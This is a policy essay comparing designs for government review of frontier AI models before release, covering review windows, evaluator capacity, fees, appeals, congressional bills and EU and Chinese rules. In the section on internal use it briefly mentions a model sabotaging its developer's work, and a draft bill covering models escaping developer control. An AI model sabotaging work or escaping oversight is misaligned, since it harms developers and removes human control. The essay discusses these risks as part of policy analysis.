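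Developers' own safety policies suggest that officials shouldn't let developers set the criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. The study scored only written policies, so some companies may act more carefully than theirs require. But a regulator can't catch a company misapplying a criterion as vague as "severe". Self-classification is also a poor fit for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

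### Starting before the model is finished

Evaluators with standing access to a developer's models can begin work during training. By the time the review window opens, they have their tests running and know the model's weak points. Much of the time saved by the FDA's priority vouchers similarly came from having companies submit parts of their applications early. CAISI's agreements already cover access before and after release, and waive the developers' usual terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories.

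Starting review early shifts the work but doesn't reduce it. If CAISI placed four people permanently with each of five developers, half of a staff of 40 would be occupied, even in months when a developer had nothing new. Evaluators may also test a training snapshot that differs from the released model, so they need to repeat the most important tests at the end. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their view of what is safe. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but developers might object to them taking knowledge of one company to its rival.

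### Finding more reviewers

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Outside organisations run these centres under long-term government contracts. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres to assess models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government's FedRAMP programme already divides the work this way for cloud computing services.

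These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income. Their independence from the government is more doubtful. The proposal is partly meant to check the NSA, which both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, but the centres already work with the agencies they would be checking. According to the proposal, another step would take a manageable amount of time and resources, but a contract doesn't guarantee enough staff. CERT/CC, which belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, may already have too few analysts for its work on Gold Eagle.

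Private assessors could also review models. Transformer describes a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have CAISI license independent auditors. Developers would have to hire one but wouldn't have to follow its advice. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of developers' models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

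Outsiders can also build tests for officials to run. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Such tests add capacity without giving outsiders a say in the decision. But in July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that neither the government nor outside evaluators were ready to test models at scale. If they are right, accrediting assessors would mostly move the same few experts around until more people had learned the work.

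Fees could pay for that growth, as they did at the FDA. If developers pay a fee *f* per model and an evaluator costs *c* a year, each fee pays for *f* ÷ *c* years of an evaluator's work. A fee of $323,000 would cover the 48 person-weeks in the example. A fee of $4 million, about what the FDA charges for a major drug application, would cover more than 11 person-years. Staff would grow in proportion to the number of releases, which isn't possible on a fixed budget.

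The government would probably need a law to charge such fees, and in a voluntary scheme a developer could avoid them by staying out. A large fee would also be harder on small companies. Even with the money, hiring is slow. IFP notes that senior researchers' pay exceeds the normal civil service limit, and CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST. If releases doubled in a few months, the government would collect the fees well before it could hire the evaluators. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported. Short tours make recruitment easier, but evaluators then leave just as they have become quick at the work.

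### Catching problems after release

Officials who can't finish testing before release can continue afterwards, as the FDA does with some manufacturing changes. For a hosted AI model, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Monitoring also reveals problems testers wouldn't have thought of, since millions of users try far more things than 40 evaluators can.

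Continued testing doesn't reduce the total work, because evaluators still examining the last model aren't available for the next. It also works only if people can fix the danger in time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a few weeks' notice may be enough to patch software, but that vaccines, protective equipment and other defences against biological weapons take far longer to prepare. Officials should therefore test for biological dangers before release, and can more safely leave some lesser cyber risks until later.

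### When capability changes after the review

A review covers the model as tested, but further training can make it more capable. The developer of a hosted model controls most of this training and can report it, whereas anyone can train an open-weight model, and attackers can also remove its safeguards. Testers of open-weight models therefore need to train them further and see how dangerous they become. This makes the reviews longer, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop the necessary tests now, so that a ban isn't officials' only option when a worrying model arrives.

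The software used to run a model can affect its capabilities as much as training does. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own supporting software and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex software, which METR thinks suits other kinds of work, the estimate was less than an hour, though METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. A reviewer who saw only the second result would have thought the model about a third as capable. A model's capabilities can also increase after officials have cleared it and it has been released, if somebody writes better software for it.

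De Mooy argues that many risks come from systems of several models that share information, use tools and assign each other tasks. She wants reviewers to examine what such a system can reach and how its failures spread, and to hold whoever assembles it responsible. Officials can't review every system that a bank or hospital assembles, but they could review the developers' own agent products and ask for a new test when someone finds a way of combining models that greatly improves their results. Even if no one does, a clearance should probably expire after a few months, whether or not the model has changed.

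### Use inside the company before release

Developers use new models internally before anyone outside gets them. A review timed to release comes too late for dangers that arise at this stage, such as someone stealing the model or the model sabotaging the company's work. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use, which a system focused on release fails to address. In its projection, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally for some time before it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

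California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy that covers internal use, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a company that promised only to take "appropriate" precautions would be hard to fine.

The executive order's 30 days could instead start before a developer gives a model to most of its own staff. That would address more of the danger, but it would burden developers much more, because their engineers would have to go without their best tool for a month. It would also increase λ, because officials would have to review models that the company never releases. Standing access is less burdensome. Evaluators already inside the company could check the security arrangements and run a short set of tests before wide internal use, and the full review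 would still take place before release.

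## Fixed windows compared with other designs

Officials, companies and researchers have settled the same questions about review in very different ways.

| Case | Trigger | Clock | Default at expiry | Power to block | Early access | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers | Author chooses to submit | None fixed | Author may publish at any time | No | Journal's referees | Not addressed |
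| Listed encryption products | Published lists | 30 days from a complete request, with holds | Release | Yes | Most customers in favoured countries | New request only for specified changes |
| First drug trials | Plan to test a drug on people | 30 days from receipt | Trial may start | Yes, by clinical hold | Trial participants | No new wait for further trials |
| Drug approval | Application to sell | Target of 6 to 12 months | Waiting continues | Yes | Trial and expanded-access patients | Four tiers by potential harm |
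| Bird flu papers | Government request | None | Journals decide | Not in the US; Dutch export licence | Proposed but never built | Board reviewed the revisions |
| Pathogen research, 2026 policy | Researcher's own assessment | Target of 90 days | No funding | Yes, over federal money | None | Scientists stop and report dangerous results |
| Software flaws (Project Zero) | Finder's report | 90 days, plus up to 14 | Finder publishes | No | Usually the vendor only | Each flaw separately |
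| Frontier AI models (executive order) | Classified threshold | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Not stated | Not under the order, though officials used export controls in June | Partners chosen jointly | Not addressed |
| Mythos models | Anthropic's judgement | None | Restriction continues | Anthropic decides | Vetted users | Anthropic decides each time |

Among these cases, only encryption products, first drug trials and software flaws have a fixed window that ends in release. In all three, someone can still limit the damage from a mistake. The Commerce Department can withdraw an exporter's permission, the FDA can stop a trial, and a vendor can patch a flaw after the details are public. In 1962, Congress stopped allowing medicines onto the market by default.

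### Four designs

With a fixed window and release by default, release can go ahead if the reviewer doesn't act in time. This design suits large numbers of mostly harmless cases.

If a review has a target date but no default approval, the producer keeps waiting when the reviewer is late. The strength of the target depends on the consequences the agency faces for missing it. The FDA has to explain its record to Congress when its fees come up for renewal. The 90-day target for pathogen research is much weaker because it has no such backing and applies only as far as is "practicable".

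A review can also end when the producer has shown a specified result, however long that takes. Under the FDA's change plans for AI devices, for example, each new version passes or fails on figures that the company and the agency agreed on beforehand. Such a test is hard to write because it must be set before anyone knows what the product will do. If no test is published, as with the restriction on GPT-5.6, the review is open-ended.

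Finally, access can widen in stages as the product meets conditions, as in drug trials. Each stage produces evidence for the next that laboratory testing cannot replace. But each stage needs a condition for ending it. Clozapine patients were subject to a restricted programme for ten years before the FDA decided that doctors no longer needed it.

An invented example shows how the default changes the result. Suppose a full review takes 20 days for 50% of new models, 40 days for 30% and 80 days for 20%, and that deadlines don't affect how fast anyone works.

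| Rule | Average wait for general release | Share fully reviewed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Release after 30 days | 25 days | 50% |
| One 30-day extension, then release | 34 days | 80% |
| No release without a decision | 38 days | 100% |

Requiring a decision adds only 13 days on average, and 10 of those come from the hardest fifth of models, whose developers wait 80 days instead of 30. These are probably the models that most need a full review, so the 30-day limit saves time mainly by cutting short the most useful reviews. Staged access reduces this tradeoff, because partners could have every model by day 30 while officials finished their reviews. In practice, the last rule in the table would be slower than shown, since reviewers without a deadline have less reason to finish.

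### The case for fixed windows

A company that knows the longest possible wait can reserve servers and promise customers a release date. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a compulsory 30-day review of frontier models partly for this reason. A company can budget for a scheduled review more easily than for a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5, which can cost almost any amount. Encryption exporters can already plan this way, but a 30-day guarantee is much less useful to an AI developer that doesn't know the threshold for review.

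A deadline also puts pressure on the reviewer, who otherwise loses nothing by taking another month. Drug reviews got faster under target dates, though the fees introduced with them probably caused much of the speedup.

For AI, the strongest argument for a fixed window seems to be that a deadline limits political delay. Without one, officials who don't want to refuse a model openly can keep studying it. The appeals panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* objected to the possibility of such an indefinite wait. Political influence over AI testing is a realistic worry, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the renamed CAISI had received requests to report informally to a White House office. If release is the default, officials have to give a reason for refusing a model or allow its release.

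A fixed review window limits only how long the government can delay a release. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so even a strict window would not have prevented the shutdown.

### The case against them

A fixed 30-day window is the same length whatever the risk. It is too long for a cheaper version of a familiar model and too short for a biology study that takes six weeks. Other fields have mostly dealt with this by sorting cases first. The FDA has separate targets for priority and standard reviews, and Google's Project Zero cuts its 90-day disclosure deadline to 7 days if attackers are already using a flaw. An AI scheme could similarly allow a few days for minor updates and 60 days for a model with large gains in biological capability.

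Disputed but fairly persuasive evidence from drug approvals suggests that deadlines can also produce hasty decisions. Reviewers of AI systems therefore need an option between full refusal and automatic release, such as release to partners only.

Producers can time their submissions too. A developer might submit just before Christmas, send important test results on day 28, or improve the model after officials have tested it. Counting working days would remove the advantage of submitting before a holiday. When a company sends a major amendment late in a review, the FDA postpones its target date. Clearance should cover the tested version and a published list of permitted later changes, as it does for encryption products.

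### The rules that make a window meaningful

A review window needs a start date that the reviewer can't postpone. Somebody has to check that the submission is complete, and the FDA limits that check to 60 days for new drugs. A limit of three working days would be more proportionate for a 30-day AI review, and the submission would count as complete once that limit passed.

Extensions should be allowed on only a few grounds and have a maximum length, like the FDA's single three-month extension and unlike the open-ended holds on encryption requests. For AI, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) suggests a time-limited extension, instead of automatic release, if the government runs out of capacity. This is a sensible compromise if officials can use it only once per model. Otherwise an underfunded office could keep extending the same review.

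Officials should also have to choose from a closed list of outcomes. De Mooy would allow five: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Rasser would match the remedy to the danger. If there were a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer would patch it and monitor use. If the model gave moderate help to criminals, the developer would also narrow access and keep fuller logs. Temporary restrictions would apply to dangerous capabilities with weak safeguards, and emergency orders to acute threats. If officials had had these options in June, they might have asked Anthropic for a patch, but they would first have had to agree with the company on how serious the weakness was.

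Written reasons show a developer what to fix. De Mooy wants reviewers to explain the evidence, reasoning and standard behind each decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and to specify how any restriction could be lifted. The FDA already does much of this for drugs in its complete response letters.

Appeals have to be quick, because a model may be obsolete by the time a developer wins a six-month appeal. De Mooy would send appeals to a different government authority. In Rasser's plan for emergencies, officials would have 72 hours to review a threat before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to issue a written determination. An order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. 72 hours is too short to evaluate a frontier model from scratch, but Rasser expects officials only to check a specific claim against test results they already have. That seems feasible for a model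 they reviewed before release, but much less so for a foreign model they have never tested.

Public statistics show whether officials keep to the rules. Project Zero's figures, for example, let anyone check how rarely it makes exceptions. De Mooy asks for annual figures on how many AI models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it. Quarterly figures would be better when developers release models every few weeks.

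### De Mooy's five questions as a test

De Mooy proposes judging the AI framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. Applying the same questions to two older regimes is a useful check on this test.

| Question | Encryption exports | Drug approval | Executive order scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does review cover? | Products on published lists | New drugs | Models above a classified threshold |
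| How long can it last, and what happens then? | 30 days, then release, but holds have no limit | Target date, then more waiting | Up to 30 days, then nothing stated |
| Who gets early access, and why? | Published countries and customer types | Published rules for trials and expanded access | No published criteria |
| How can a producer challenge a decision? | Appeal within the Commerce Department | Hearing, then the courts | No appeal in the order |
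| What does the public learn? | The rules and the questionnaire | Approvals and performance against targets | Neither the framework nor CAISI's findings |

The test clearly separates the AI scheme from the other two. But drug approval fails De Mooy's second question because she wants release by default, and few people would want medicines to go on sale that way. Published targets, reasons and appeals can apparently make up for the lack of release by default. Waiting is probably the better default for open-weight AI models too.

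De Mooy also overstates the protections in existing law by calling written reasons and appeals the minimum that regulated parties get in every other field, including export controls. The June directive against Anthropic was an export control, and the company said the directive included no details of the security concern.

The five questions don't cover money or staff. A government office could publish good answers to all of them and still lack the staff to do the testing. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. A sixth question should therefore be how many qualified people will examine each model.

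The fourth question also raises a difficulty. If the decision to release belongs to the companies, as the White House maintains, a developer has no government decision to appeal. A right of appeal makes sense only once the government admits that its decision is binding.

### Should review be binding?

Before Trump signed the order, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed compulsory approval. In its paper *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that AI models are closer to publications than to medicines, and that American law normally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it beforehand. Castro also expects approvals to be slow and political, and points out that foreign developers would keep releasing models. The paper recommends giving CAISI more money and having it test models in cooperation with their developers.

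The comparison with publishing has some legal force, since *Bernstein* left open how far the government may review source code before publication. If courts treated a model as speech, compulsory review would probably need short deadlines and quick access to a judge, as film censorship did after *Freedman v. Maryland*. Castro's argument about speed is less convincing. It uses the example of new aircraft, which take five to nine years to certify, but encryption reviewers have worked with a 30-day window since 2000.

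The point about foreign models is harder to answer, because American review can only give defenders time until foreign open-weight models catch up. But voluntary cooperation has a weakness too, since it didn't protect Anthropic from the June directive.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it considers the White House's informal process worse in some ways. A formal regulator has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and stay within the powers Congress gave it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get its models back. Cato wants Congress to write a statute limited to significant risks, with checks on the officials who apply it. Opponents and supporters of review therefore agree on much of the procedure.

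OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reproduces and criticises, would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once the agency had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint also calls for thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation.

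Khan objects that this scheme would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The objection is strong for catastrophic risks, because companies would still be liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. For ordinary software risks, a public warning from government testers might be enough, because business customers would be reluctant to buy a model that had just failed its evaluation.

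Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours compulsory third-party testing with a government veto. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. According to Quartz (2026), the threshold for these rules would include training with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the government could block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*).

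By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays these terms and adds that evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

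*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic says the draft represents its June proposals. A published threshold is more predictable than an unexplained letter, but "imminent" sets a high bar before release. Testers can show that a model would help someone build a weapon, but rarely that a particular person is about to use it.

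### The proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had before it three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
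| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, most closely resembles drug approval. Under a licensing law, a slow review keeps a model off the market unless Congress sets a deadline after which approval is automatic. FRONTIER leaves developers the most freedom.

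The SAFE AI discussion draft covers use inside the company as well as public release, so officials could catch dangers that a review timed to release would miss. CAISI could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power for serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. A developer releasing a model every six weeks would release about 13 in that time.

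None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. When Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, its supporters wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A separate Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER bill, so SAFE AI was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

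The White House was meanwhile extending the voluntary approach. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four goals of an accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor can examine a company between releases, when a review window would be closed, but a nonbinding accord gives nobody the power to stop a model.

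### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act lets developers decide when to release a general-purpose model, without official approval, but sets out duties they must meet. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model's withdrawal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such rules, with developers adopting and publishing safety frameworks.

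China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI use a different trigger, requiring a provider to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The general rules on algorithms allow filing up to ten working days after launch and give officials 30 working days to process a complete filing. In practice, providers of public chatbots have had to finish a separate registration before launch, so the procedure works much like a licence. Officials pay close attention to politically forbidden content, which American reviewers of cyber capabilities don't look for. The measures exempt services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a powerful model for internal use without filing it.
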